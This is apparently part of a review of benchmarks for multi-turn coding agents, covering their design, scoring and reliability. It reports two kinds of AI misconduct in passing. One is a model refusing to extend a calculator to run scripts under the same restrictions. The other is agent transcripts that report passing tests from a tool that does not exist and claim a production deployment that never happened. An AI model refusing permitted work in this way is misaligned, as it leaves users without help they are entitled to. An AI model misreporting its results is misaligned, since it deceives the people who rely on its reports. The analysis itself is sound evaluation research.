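MT-Sec has 2,376 tasks, which GPT-4o made by turning 792 single-turn tasks into three-turn conversations. People checked the results and rewrote the faulty ones. Each original task appears in three versions:

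- **Expansion** adds features in each turn. The user might want a function that runs a system command, first without arguments, then with one, then with any number.
- **Editing** has the user change an earlier request.
- **Refactoring** asks for tidier code that does the same thing.

All three end with the same goal as the original, so the original tests still apply. These tests run only after the last turn. About half of the tasks require a short program, usually a single function, and the rest require a self-contained backend, the part of a website or app that runs on a server. None of the tasks involves changing an existing project.

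Without a coding agent, GPT-5 wrote correct and secure code for 51.4% of the single-turn tasks. On the multi-turn versions, it did so for 34.9% of expansion tasks, 40.0% of editing tasks and 44.3% of refactoring tasks, an average drop of 11.7 points. Rawal and colleagues report an overall drop of 20% to 27%, but that range best describes the expansion tasks when GPT-5 ran inside one of three coding agents.

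GPT-5's score fell in the expansion tasks mostly because its programs no longer worked, rather than because of security flaws. The share of its answers that were correct but insecure rose by only one percentage point, from 10.9% to 11.9%. A benchmark that reported only the combined score for correctness and security would not show this.

Rawal and colleagues tested whether the longer input caused the drop in scores. They kept three turns but replaced the first two with unrelated tasks. On a subset of the benchmark, o4-mini scored 56.8% in a single turn, 58% after the unrelated tasks and 38.7% in the expansion conversations. Longer input alone therefore didn't cause the drop, and the model had trouble when it had to build on earlier turns.

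Models did even worse when asked for a list of changes instead of the whole program. In the editing tasks, o4-mini fell from 48.1% to 37.7% and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B from 42.9% to 22.6%. This matters for real projects, where rewriting every file after each request would be impractical.

Some models also became more cautious. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of the multi-turn editing and expansion requests, although no model refused a single-turn task. In one case, it wrote a safe calculator for arithmetic expressions but refused to extend it to run Python scripts under the same restrictions. Refusals are too rare to explain much of the drop.

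### Newer agents and longer lists of rules

MTAC-IFBench, the most recent of the five benchmarks, most closely resembles a working session with a coding agent. The agent first creates the skeleton of a program, then adds and changes features over an average of seven turns. It must also follow rules, such as those on file names, comments, testing and the order of its work. Some rules are in a policy file that applies to the whole project, and others are in the user's messages. The benchmark has 100 projects and checks 9,133 rules, or about 13 per turn.

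Wen and colleagues ran the models in Claude Code. Scripts checked the simple rules, and a judge agent checked the others. On a sample of 400 rules, both methods matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

| Model | Rules obeyed, turns 1–2 | Rules obeyed, turns 9–10 | Turns with every rule obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 8.7% |
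| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 11.1% |

The scores in the last column are low largely because there are so many rules. If a model had an 80% chance of obeying each of 13 independent rules, it would obey all of them only about 6% of the time. The share of rules obeyed is a better measure of how a model copes with a long session, and it varies a lot between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro started close to Claude Opus 4.6 and finished 18 points behind.

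Conversation length does not fully explain the decline, because later turns also involve a larger program and only the longer projects have a ninth or tenth turn. Wen and colleagues, unlike Rawal and colleagues, have no single-turn version for comparison. Wen and colleagues tested newer models than the other four studies did, but none of the five studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

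The agents did much better at producing working software than at following the rules perfectly. With Claude Opus 4.6, 98% of the finished projects ran and 90.2% of the requested functions worked. Testing only the final program would have missed most of the broken rules. Some of these rules are about how the agent should work and don't affect how the program behaves.

Across all the models, rules in the policy file held up better over time than rules in the user's messages. A developer who wants a rule to last should probably put it in the file. The models also had more trouble when a user replaced an old rule, as the shop user did with refunds, than when a user added a new one, perhaps because the old version was still in the conversation.

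## How are tool use and question answering tested over many turns?

Developers also ask coding assistants to explore a project and explain what they find. LoCoBench-Agent from Salesforce and CodeAssistBench from Amazon, both released in 2025, test these skills over several turns. LoCoBench-Agent measures how the agent worked and how tidy its code looks. CodeAssistBench has an LLM judge grade the conversation, and that judge agreed with a human engineer only about 61% of the time. Neither benchmark bases its score on running tests on the agent's code.

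### LoCoBench-Agent: eight tools and up to 50 turns

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoCoBench-Agent*, started with the 8,000 single-shot scenarios of LoCoBench, whose projects a language model had generated. There are 1,000 projects in ten languages, and the tasks include finding bugs, adding features, refactoring and reviewing security. In LoCoBench, the model receives all the relevant code at once. In the new version, the agent usually starts with only the task, the project's README and a list of file names. It has to find everything else with eight tools:

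- four that read, write, edit and list files
- two that find files by name
- one that searches the code for an exact pattern
- one that searches the code by meaning, so that "rounding" might also find a function called `to_cents`

A session is supposed to move from exploring to planning, then to writing code and checking it. It ends when the task is complete, a critical error occurs, or the agent reaches 50 turns or one hour. The harness shortens the agent's input as the context window fills. When the window is 40% full, the harness reduces files the agent hasn't opened recently to outlines. At 60%, it summarizes the older conversation, and at 95% it keeps only the last two turns and the current state of the project.

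The scenarios have four levels of difficulty, meant to range from 10,000 to 1 million tokens. These sizes probably overstate how much code the agent has to deal with. The median project has 5,800 lines and the largest about 41,000. One example from the hardest level, which should have at least 500,000 tokens, has just 11 files, so each file would have to average more than 45,000 tokens.

### Do the turns come from a user?

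The published transcripts alternate between "user" and "assistant" messages. In one, the user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to change a gateway (a program that passes web requests on to other servers) so that it can load new routes without a restart. In the next four user messages, which would fit almost any project, the user tells the agent to keep exploring, analyse the architecture, implement improvements and continue implementing them. In other transcripts, the user sometimes adds a detail, such as that a new design must stay compatible with the old one, but doesn't object to anything the agent has done.

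LoCoBench-Agent has user turns, but after the first message the agent learns nearly everything from its tools. Qiu and colleagues use "multi-turn" loosely enough that their comparison table lists even SWE-bench as partly multi-turn.

The transcripts are also doubtful records of what happened. None of the eight tools can run code, yet in the gateway example the agent calls a tool named `run_tests` and reports that all eight tests passed. The agent created five new files but changed none of the old ones, including the one that tells the compiler what to build, so the finished gateway might not use the new code. Another transcript, about refactoring a Java project, ends with the claim that the new version is in production and that other people have already contributed three plugins, which can't have happened in a sandbox.

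### Correct work or mere activity?

Qiu and colleagues score each session with nine measures. Five of them make up the comprehension score:

- how many different tools the agent used, and how often its tool calls succeeded
- whether it referred correctly to earlier files and names, and stayed on topic
- whether names, imports and style were consistent across the files it changed
- whether its imports and references pointed to things that exist
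- whether its code was readable, maintainable and documented

The other four make up the efficiency score:

- whether the code avoids slow patterns, such as loops inside loops
- whether it avoids wasting memory
- how many relevant files the agent read compared with the number it changed
- what share of the changed files it had read first

None of the nine measures uses a test result. In the online shop, an `invoice_total` that rounds yen to two decimals could score as well as the correct version if it had clear names, valid imports and no slow loops. Qiu and colleagues include compiling and passing tests in their success criteria for each scenario, but none of the formulas use them.

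Some of the measures reward activity. The first one, which they call the "execution success rate", is

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{\text{different tools used}}{\text{tools available}} \times \frac{\text{successful tool calls}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

An agent that finds the right file, reads it and edits it without an error scores 0.375 because it has used three of the eight tools, but it would score 1 if it also tried the other five without needing them.

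The published formula for the measure of reading files first lowers an agent's score for every new file, because an agent can't read a file before creating it. This may explain the low scores, which range from 0.415 to 0.521 on a scale that starts at 0.40. These scores mean that agents had first read only 3% to 24% of the files they changed.

The table shows the main results. The third column leaves out the tool measure and averages the other four comprehension measures.

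| Model | Comprehension | Without the tool measure | Efficiency | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.744 | 0.706 | 0.600 | 19.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.633 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.726 | 0.688 | 0.604 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.723 | 0.704 | 0.621 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.721 | 0.685 | 0.631 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 10.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first only because the score includes the range of tools a model uses. Without that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also scores within 0.005 of GPT-5, which casts doubt on whether the score reflects how well a model understands code.

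The first of Qiu and colleagues' two main conclusions from these scores is that agents cope remarkably well with long inputs, because comprehension hardly changes between the easiest and hardest levels. Claude Sonnet 4's comprehension score even rises from 0.711 to 0.730, but the whole increase comes from its tool measure, which rises from 0.743 to 0.843. The model evidently used a wider range of tools on the harder projects, or made fewer failed calls. It is unknown whether it solved as many of the tasks.

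The second conclusion is that there is a "fundamental" trade-off between comprehension and efficiency, based on a correlation of −0.42. This is weak evidence because it comes from only six models. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between the published scores is about zero.

The benchmark is more useful for describing how agents behave. On the same tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed an average of about 4.4 files per session and GPT-5 about 1.1. This difference might interest a team choosing an assistant, but the team would still have to find out which changes were right.

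### CodeAssistBench: turning an answered question into a test

*CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that developers asked on GitHub. A language model filtered the threads, keeping those where someone else solved a specific technical problem and the person asking confirmed that it was solved. This left 3,286 issues from 214 repositories in seven languages. To save money, the researchers tested models on a sample of 544.

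To replace hidden tests, a language model reads the whole thread for each issue and writes a short list of satisfaction conditions that an answer must meet to give the user what they need. A condition should state what the user needs, not how to provide it. For the shop, "yen totals have no decimals" would be a good condition. "Call `round_price`" would be too specific, because another solution might work, and "a working invoice" would be too vague to check. Each condition also needs an explanation that points to evidence in the thread, and a second check discards any condition without one.

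Three human reviewers then examined the conditions for each of 70 issues. They accepted 86.3% of the conditions, but in 34.3% of the reviews they felt that at least one was missing. That share ranged from 3.3% for C to 73.3% for C++. Kim and colleagues suggest that these gaps may penalize models unfairly. Wrong conditions would penalize a good answer, but missing ones seem more likely to help models, since an answer can meet every listed condition and still leave out something the user needed.

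Three language models take part in each test:

1. The simulated user posts the original question.
2. The assistant, which the benchmark calls the maintainer, searches the repository and replies.
3. The user compares the reply with the satisfaction conditions. If something is missing, it asks a follow-up question, modelled on similar replies from real threads.
4. The conversation ends when the user is satisfied or after ten replies from the assistant.
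5. The judge reads the conversation and gives a verdict.

The judge marks an answer "correct" if it is technically accurate and meets all the conditions, "partially correct" if it has minor flaws or meets only some of the conditions, and "incorrect" otherwise. The judge also decides whether the answer was too long, too short or about right, but this doesn't affect the verdict.

### One issue, from question to verdict

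One issue is about remapping ports in Docker. A port is a numbered entrance through which programs on a network reach each other, and two programs can't normally use the same one on the same machine. The file `docker-compose.yml` lists which ports each container uses. The solution was an explanation that the proxy (a program that forwards traffic to the others) didn't need an exposed port, and a version of the file without conflicts.

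The benchmark turned the thread into three satisfaction conditions and gave the question to several models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's solution missed key requirements. GPT-4.1 Mini met all three conditions, which is required for a "correct" verdict.

For an issue like this one, the judge also sees whether the software builds in Docker. This evidence is useful but limited, because the instructions for creating these environments are to build the project without running it or its tests, and a project can build even if two programs are set to use the same port. The environments also aren't always available. The automated process built them for 238 of the 294 issues that depended on a particular setup.

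### Original results and later releases

Kim and colleagues tested six models and reported separate results for repositories created after the models were trained. The models answered between 7.22% and 16.49% of the issues from these recent repositories correctly. They did much better on the full collection, which includes repositories of any age. In JavaScript, for example, the best models got 44% right in the full collection and 15.4% in the recent one. The models may have seen some of the older threads in training, or the newer projects may use libraries they hadn't learned about.

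The paper contrasts these results with scores of 70% to 83% on questions in the style of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. That comparison doesn't show that multiple turns make the task harder, because the questions, the grading and the need to search a project also differ.

Conversations that ended in a correct answer usually took two or three replies, about the same as the original threads. Those that ended in an incorrect answer took one or two more, as the user kept asking for what was missing. These conversations are much shorter than the real coding sessions in *SWE-chat*.

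Amazon has since released smaller, human-checked sets of issues. The January 2026 version of the paper describes 149 issues, and *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 135. The newest release has 274 issues in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go, C and C++. It adds Go and drops C#, and people have also reviewed its satisfaction conditions.

In *ReConMem*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on 268 of the 274 issues, because the projects for the other six could no longer be set up. An assistant that kept the full conversation in its input got 63 right (23.5%) and 99 partially right (36.9%). Their memory system raised the number of correct answers to 74.

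These scores can't be compared with those from 2025 to measure progress, even though they look better. The issues are different, humans have reviewed the conditions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played both the user and the judge. Any of these changes could raise or lower the scores.

### Two meanings of "turn" and "success"

| | LoCoBench-Agent | CodeAssistBench |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | projects generated by a language model | real questions on GitHub |
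| What the agent produces | mostly changed files | an answer in words |
| What counts as a turn | in the transcripts, each user or assistant message | each reply from the assistant |
| What the user adds | usually a prompt to start the next phase | questions about what is still missing |
| What counts as success | high averages on nine measures | a "correct" verdict from the judge |

A long session in LoCoBench-Agent mainly shows that the agent kept exploring or editing, whereas a long conversation in CodeAssistBench usually means that the user is still waiting for a satisfactory answer. The number of turns in CodeAssistBench is therefore much closer to what a user would care about.

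CodeAssistBench also defines success better. Its conditions come from real people's needs, and an agent can't meet them by using more tools. The results depend on how well a judge applies those conditions, so they are noisier than those from LoCoBench-Agent's formula for tool use, which gives the same result every time. CodeAssistBench is probably still more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether agents help people, because LoCoBench-Agent's formula doesn't measure that.

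### How far can the judge's grade be trusted?

Kim and colleagues checked the judge by having two software engineers grade 310 answers using the same instructions. The table shows how often each pair agreed.

| | The two engineers | Judge and engineer 1 | Judge and engineer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical correctness | 75.2% | 65.2% | 53.9% |
| Length of the answer | 84.8% | 79.0% | 74.8% |
| Final verdict | 74.8% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
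| All three combined | 78.3% | 70.2% | 61.6% |

The paper reports that the judge reached 84.2% of the level of agreement between humans. That figure includes judgments about length, which are the easiest to agree on and don't count towards the score. On the verdict alone, the judge agreed with an engineer 61.3% of the time on average. The engineers' reported kappa of 0.62 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) implies that two people guessing would have agreed about 34% of the time. The judge is therefore much better than chance but clearly worse than a second engineer.

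Even the two engineers disagreed on a quarter of the answers, so no judge could always agree with both. Judging may be difficult partly because one verdict has to sum up an entire conversation. The judge in *SLR-Eval* did much better with narrow yes-or-no questions. CodeAssistBench already has a list of conditions, so reporting how many each answer met might be more reliable than a single label.

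Some of the judge's mistakes will cancel out over hundreds of issues, so a large difference between two models is probably real. But a consistent preference for confident answers, for example, would give a model that sounds confident an advantage on every issue. The agreement rates don't show whether the judge has such a preference or is generally too strict or too lenient.

Kim and colleagues offer a second argument for the judge, based on running three successive Claude models on the 149 checked issues. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 12 right, and Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each got 18. Kim and colleagues take the similar results as a sign that the judge is stable, but the results are equally consistent with a judge that fails to detect better answers.

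The uncertainty matters most when researchers use the benchmark to compare small changes. *CODESTRUCT* gave agents tools that read and edit whole functions by name, and reported gains of 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points on CodeAssistBench, or roughly one to six more correct answers out of 135. A real improvement is plausible because every model tested gained, and the same tools raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, where tests decide the result. The CodeAssistBench scores alone would be weak evidence of an improvement.

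The judge could also do more checking. According to the documentation for Amazon Science's *CodeAssistBench*, the default judge makes a single pass, while an optional version also explores the repository and can revise its assessment up to ten times. This should help it catch answers that refer to nonexistent functions. It uses five to ten times as many tokens, and the documentation describes its accuracy as "significantly better" without giving a figure. Comparing its assessments with the same two engineers' verdicts would show whether the extra tokens are worthwhile.

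## Can an agent keep its own code working as requirements change?

EvoCode-Bench, released in May 2026, runs tests on an agent's code after every user turn. The best of the 13 agents tested earned 54.0% of the available credit when it had to build on its own earlier code, but it passed 76.7% of the same rounds when each started from correct code. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this gap to problems that build up in an agent's own work. The scoring rules also account for some of the gap, and it's hard to tell how much would remain without them.

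### One workspace and a growing set of tests

The benchmark has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in total. In each round, the agent gets a message, changes the code and reports that it has finished. The harness then runs cumulative tests. If they all pass, the agent gets the next message in the same conversation and keeps its files. If any test fails, the run ends and every remaining round counts as failed.

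The blog post *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes one task, which involves `buildctl`, a tool that builds the parts of a program in the right order. The first message specifies the tool in detail, including a rule that if one part fails to build, the tool must carry on with the parts that don't depend on it. Round 2 adds variables and lets one settings file import another. Round 5 reverses the rule about failures. The tool must now start nothing new after a failure, mark the remaining parts as cancelled and offer the old behaviour as an option. The tests for the old rule change to match, while the tests for variables, imports and the other features stay.

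Almost half of the rounds (110) correct earlier behaviour or overturn an earlier assumption, as round 5 does here. In 16 tasks, the follow-up messages are short, and the agent has to work out the details from the conversation and the code. Six tasks spell out every round in full, and four keep the requirements in a project document that changes between rounds.

Engineers wrote the messages, the tests and a reference solution for every round. The tests check only what the program does, because two agents may organize their code differently. The messages are fixed in advance, as in CodeIF-Bench.

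### MT@4 and SR

MT@4 is the multi-round score. Each agent makes four separate attempts at a task, and a round earns credit if at least one attempt passes it:

$$\text{MT@4} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D}\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\max_{a \le 4} r_{t,a,i}$$

Here $D$ is the set of tasks, $N_t$ is the number of rounds in task $t$, and $r_{t,a,i}$ is 1 if attempt $a$ passes round $i$ and 0 if it fails or never reaches that round.

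SR is the single-round score. The harness applies the reference solutions for all earlier rounds, and the agent gets one attempt at the next round. If $s_{t,i}$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure,

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\sum_{t}\sum_{i} s_{t,i}}{\sum_{t} N_t}$$

(SR-Eval is a different benchmark, although its "golden" setting also replaces the model's earlier code with correct code.)

Suppose the online shop were a task with five rounds. A dash means that the run had already ended.

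| Round | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | MT@4 credit | Single-round test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add up invoices | pass | pass | fail | pass | 1 | pass |
| 2. No decimals for yen | fail | pass | – | pass | 1 | pass |
| 3. Leave out refunded lines | – | pass | – | fail | 1 | fail |
| 4. Show refunds as negative | – | fail | – | – | 0 | pass |
| 5. Add a tax line | – | – | – | – | 0 | pass |

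The agent's MT@4 is 3/5, or 60%, which is the score of its best attempt. The average over the four attempts is 30%. Its SR is 4/5, or 80%, because after failing round 3 it still attempts rounds 4 and 5, starting from correct code.

The two scores also weight tasks differently. MT@4 counts every task equally, while SR counts every round equally, so a 15-round task affects SR three times as much as a 5-round task.

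### The results

| Agent | MT@4 | SR | Tasks finished in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 54.0% | 76.7% | 11 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 74.4% | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 44.0% | 78.9% | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36.2% | 63.9% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.9% | 59.0% | 6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 17.3% | 7.9% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7% | 46.7% | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.6% | 44.1% | 0 |

SR is about 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4 for every agent except MiMo. All of these models are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

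Shen and colleagues stress that the two scores rank the agents differently, since Opus 4.6 comes first on SR and third on MT@4. But among the 11 agents other than Opus 4.6 and MiMo, the only change is that two neighbours, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, swap places. Opus 4.6 led Opus 4.7 on SR by just five rounds out of 227. Its ten-point deficit on MT@4 is larger but amounts to only 2.6 tasks. Opus 4.6 also ran at its default reasoning setting, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran at a high one.

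MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from Xiaomi, is the only agent whose MT@4 exceeds its SR. Shen and colleagues point out that 60% of its multi-round failures came in round 1, but that should lower its MT@4, not its SR. MiMo finished three whole tasks on its own code yet passed only 18 of the 227 rounds when it started from correct code, which is strange. Having four attempts instead of one helps MT@4 a little, but a technical fault in the single-round runs would explain the result more simply. MiMo was the only model listed with an OpenRouter address, which may be relevant, but nothing published confirms a fault. Its SR is probably best ignored until someone repeats those runs.

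Averaged over all 13 agents, the MT@4 pass rate fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 26.9% in round 3 and 21.3% in round 5. This rate can't rise on a given set of tasks because a run ends at its first failure. All 26 tasks have at least five rounds, so the pass rates also show how often an agent that passed one round passed the next in at least one attempt. This happened 78% of the time in round 2, 74% in round 3, 85% in round 4 and 93% in round 5. Agents were less likely to fail in rounds 4 and 5, probably because the weaker agents and harder tasks had already dropped out.

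Many failures happen in round 1, before an agent has any earlier code of its own to break. On average, an agent failed this round in all four attempts on 53.3% of tasks, which is understandable because the round requires building a substantial system. An agent that can't build it still gets SR credit for extending the reference version, so the gap between the scores widens without any regression. This matters most for the six weakest agents, which had 57.4% of their failures in the first fifth of a task, compared with 14.4% for the top three.

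### How much of the gap is arithmetic?

Stopping at the first failure would push MT@4 below SR even for an agent that handled its own code perfectly well. Suppose Opus 4.7 has a 0.767 chance of passing any round, no matter who wrote the earlier code. In a single attempt, its chance of passing the first $i$ rounds is $0.767^i$. The chance that at least one of four independent attempts gets that far is $1-(1-0.767^i)^4$. A task has about nine rounds on average, so the expected score is

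$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left[1-\left(1-0.767^i\right)^4\right] \approx 0.69$$

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt passes it | 76.7% | 58.8% | 45.1% | 34.6% | 26.5% | 20.4% | 15.6% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 33% |
| At least one of four does | 99.7% | 97.1% | 90.9% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.8% | 49.3% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 69% |

The scoring rules alone would therefore lower 76.7% to about 69%, or to about 71% with the benchmark's actual mix of task lengths. The real score was 54.0%, so the first estimate leaves about 15 points unexplained.

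Those 15 points aren't a reliable measure of how much an agent loses by building on its own code, because the calculation wrongly assumes that every round is equally hard and that the four attempts are independent. Suppose an agent always passes seven rounds of a nine-round task and never passes the other two. Its SR is 78% wherever the two hard rounds fall. Its MT@4 is also 78% if they come at the end, but zero if one of them comes first, even though the agent hasn't damaged its own code in either case.

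Extra attempts also help less when the difficulty is uneven, because an agent that can't do a round will fail it on all four attempts. If all four attempts always ended the same way, the expected MT@4 would be 33%, the same as for one attempt. The attempts in EvoCode-Bench were far from independent. In round 1, agents passed an average of 46.7% of tasks at least once and 31.4% all four times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an agent that passed 46.7% of tasks at least once would be expected to pass fewer than 0.1% all four times.

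Either uneven difficulty or a separate weakness in maintaining code could by itself account for the missing 15 points. To tell them apart, researchers could run the single-round test several times for every round, multiply the pass rates across each task's rounds, and compare the result with how far the agents actually got. The published SR uses one attempt per round, which is too few for this comparison.

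Comparing models gives the best hint of a separate weakness. The same calculation predicts an MT@4 of 64% for GPT-5.5 and 74% for Opus 4.6. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 12 points below the prediction and Opus 4.6 scored 30 points below. Uneven difficulty is a less natural explanation for a difference that large, but it is still possible, since different rounds may be hard for different models and each task is worth almost four points.

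Shen and colleagues also argue that 57.0% of the rounds agents failed in the multi-round runs were solvable from correct code. This share rises from 15.0% in round 1 to more than 80% beyond round 12. But the count seems to include rounds that never ran. It covers 2,931 failures in round 7, while a separate analysis of runs that reached round 6 found only 54 failures there. If most of the later "failures" are zeros the harness filled in after an earlier failure, the rising share mostly reflects the gap between the two scores. Counting only the first failed round in each run would be much more informative.

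The recorded reasons for failure are also inconclusive. For weak, middling and strong agents alike, 87% to 90% of failures were mainly due to a requirement the agent hadn't implemented. *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* calls regressions the real bottleneck, citing their 35% share of the top agents' failures in round 2, but that is only six of 17. Earlier code may still contribute to the other failures, since a poor design can make a new feature harder to add.

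Agents did best on the four tasks that keep their requirements in a project document, averaging 50.1% against about 21% on the others. The document may well have helped, since MTAC-IFBench also found that agents kept following rules in a file more reliably than rules in messages. But there are only four such tasks, and they may also have been easier.

### What happens if the conversation continues after a failure?

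Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, measured regressions more directly. They took 542 short Python tasks from enhanced versions of HumanEval and a similar benchmark, and put every task through the same eight turns:

1. Write the function.
2. Check for invalid inputs.
3. Accept numbers written as text.
4. Save results for reuse.
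5. Add new functionality.
6. Turn the function into a class.
7. Add logging and usage statistics.
8. Make the algorithm faster.

After each turn, the harness reran the original function's tests, and the conversation continued whether or not they passed. From turn 6, the harness changed only how the tests call the code. The tests don't check any of the new features, so a falling score means the code has lost some of its original behaviour.

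| Model | Tests passed, turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6% | 80.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5% | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7% | 49.5% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5% | 24.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 49.5% | 31.6% |

Some of these losses came in tasks that the model had solved perfectly at first. Depending on the model, 45.9% to 81.7% of such tasks failed at least one original test after turn 8. The model had already shown that it could write the function, so these failures are better evidence of a separate weakness than the gap between MT@4 and SR is.

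These rates are probably too high for current agents, because the models are old and had to answer without running any code. FeatureLoop's newer models had a regression rate of 11.4%. The fixed requests also don't suit every function. For example, a function that reverses text should turn "012" into "210", so asking it to accept numbers written as text is awkward.

In Ma and colleagues' results, at least two models appear to have made a sustained recovery, although they write that none did. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B rose from 24.7% in turn 3 to 56.8% in turn 6, and Qwen3-32B rose from 49.5% to 66.5%. EvoCode-Bench would have ended those runs at the first failure and missed the recovery. Shen and colleagues accept this drawback because, if a run continued after a failure, a later failure could come from either the new request or earlier damage.

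Four of the researchers classified 384 failures. In 28.6%, new input checks rejected valid inputs, and in 26.6%, new logic contradicted the old logic. Fewer (21.1%) involved a forgotten or partly forgotten requirement.

Reminding the models of earlier requirements helped only a little. With a recap before each request, DeepSeek-V3's final score rose from 75.8% to 80.1% and Llama's from 31.6% to 35.8%. A second method, the "verification gate", reran the old tests after every turn. If the score had dropped, the model got its last working version back and one more try. This raised the final scores to 87.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 47.3% for Llama.

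Part of DeepSeek's gain is luck, because it also scored 3.5 points higher in turn 1, before the gate was active. Llama's turn-1 score was the same in both runs. The gate used the same tests that determine the score, so it would help less with behaviour that no test covers. Even so, a developer who already has tests can get much of this benefit by having the agent run them after every change.

### Does the code itself get worse?

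Code can pass its tests and still become harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures both correctness and code quality as agents extend their own programs. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, the stages at which requirements are added. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. At later checkpoints, the tool must handle JavaScript and C++, recognize patterns in the structure of the code, make automatic fixes and support three more languages. An agent whose first version assumes Python throughout will have a lot to rewrite.

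As in EvoCode-Bench, each checkpoint starts from whatever the agent left behind. But a failure doesn't end the run, and the agent sees only its code and the new specification, without the earlier conversation. Orlanski and colleagues report three solve rates:

- **Strict:** the code passes all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints.
- **Isolated:** it passes all the current checkpoint's own tests.
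- **Core:** it passes the tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows.

No agent in the original study solved a whole problem. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has newer results, and they are only slightly better:

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 |
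| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 |

The large drop from core to isolated shows that agents mostly fail on error handling and on cases they had to infer from the specification. Some of the tests for these may be as debatable as the ones OpenAI criticized in SWE-bench Verified.

About half of the checkpoints that pass their own tests fail an older test. Some of those older tests may never have passed, so this share isn't a regression rate. If an agent makes a mistake at the second checkpoint and doesn't notice, it will also fail the strict test at every later checkpoint. The core rate also fell, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. SR includes a run that starts from correct code, but there is no such run here, so the core rate may have fallen because the later checkpoints are harder.

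To measure quality, Orlanski and colleagues calculate how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. They call this share structural erosion. Each function $f$ gets a "mass":

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

SLOC is the number of lines of code, and CC is the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. Every `if` or loop adds a path. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose the shop has one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, and four with 3 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √100 = 120, and the four small ones have a combined mass of 4 × 3 × √25 = 60, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into two equal halves would bring erosion to zero. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are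 duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. By the end, it handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, although one shared helper function would have been enough.

The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion also rose in 53% of those projects. It grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the steps aren't comparable. An agent's step adds a whole set of features to a small program. For the open-source projects, Orlanski and colleagues randomly sampled up to 30 commits from each history, so each step covers everything between one sampled commit and the next, which can be many changes, often in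 a much larger program.

It's also unclear whether erosion makes the next change more likely to fail. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018), and program length was a better predictor (−0.212). Eroded code was slightly more expensive to extend, but the cost of the next checkpoint correlated more strongly with program length (0.502) than with erosion (0.167).

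Asking for cleaner code didn't make the agents more successful either. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it solved only 18 checkpoints by the strict measure instead of 29. People might still find the cleaner code easier to review and maintain, but the researchers didn't test that.

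## Does a task become harder when the user reveals it gradually?

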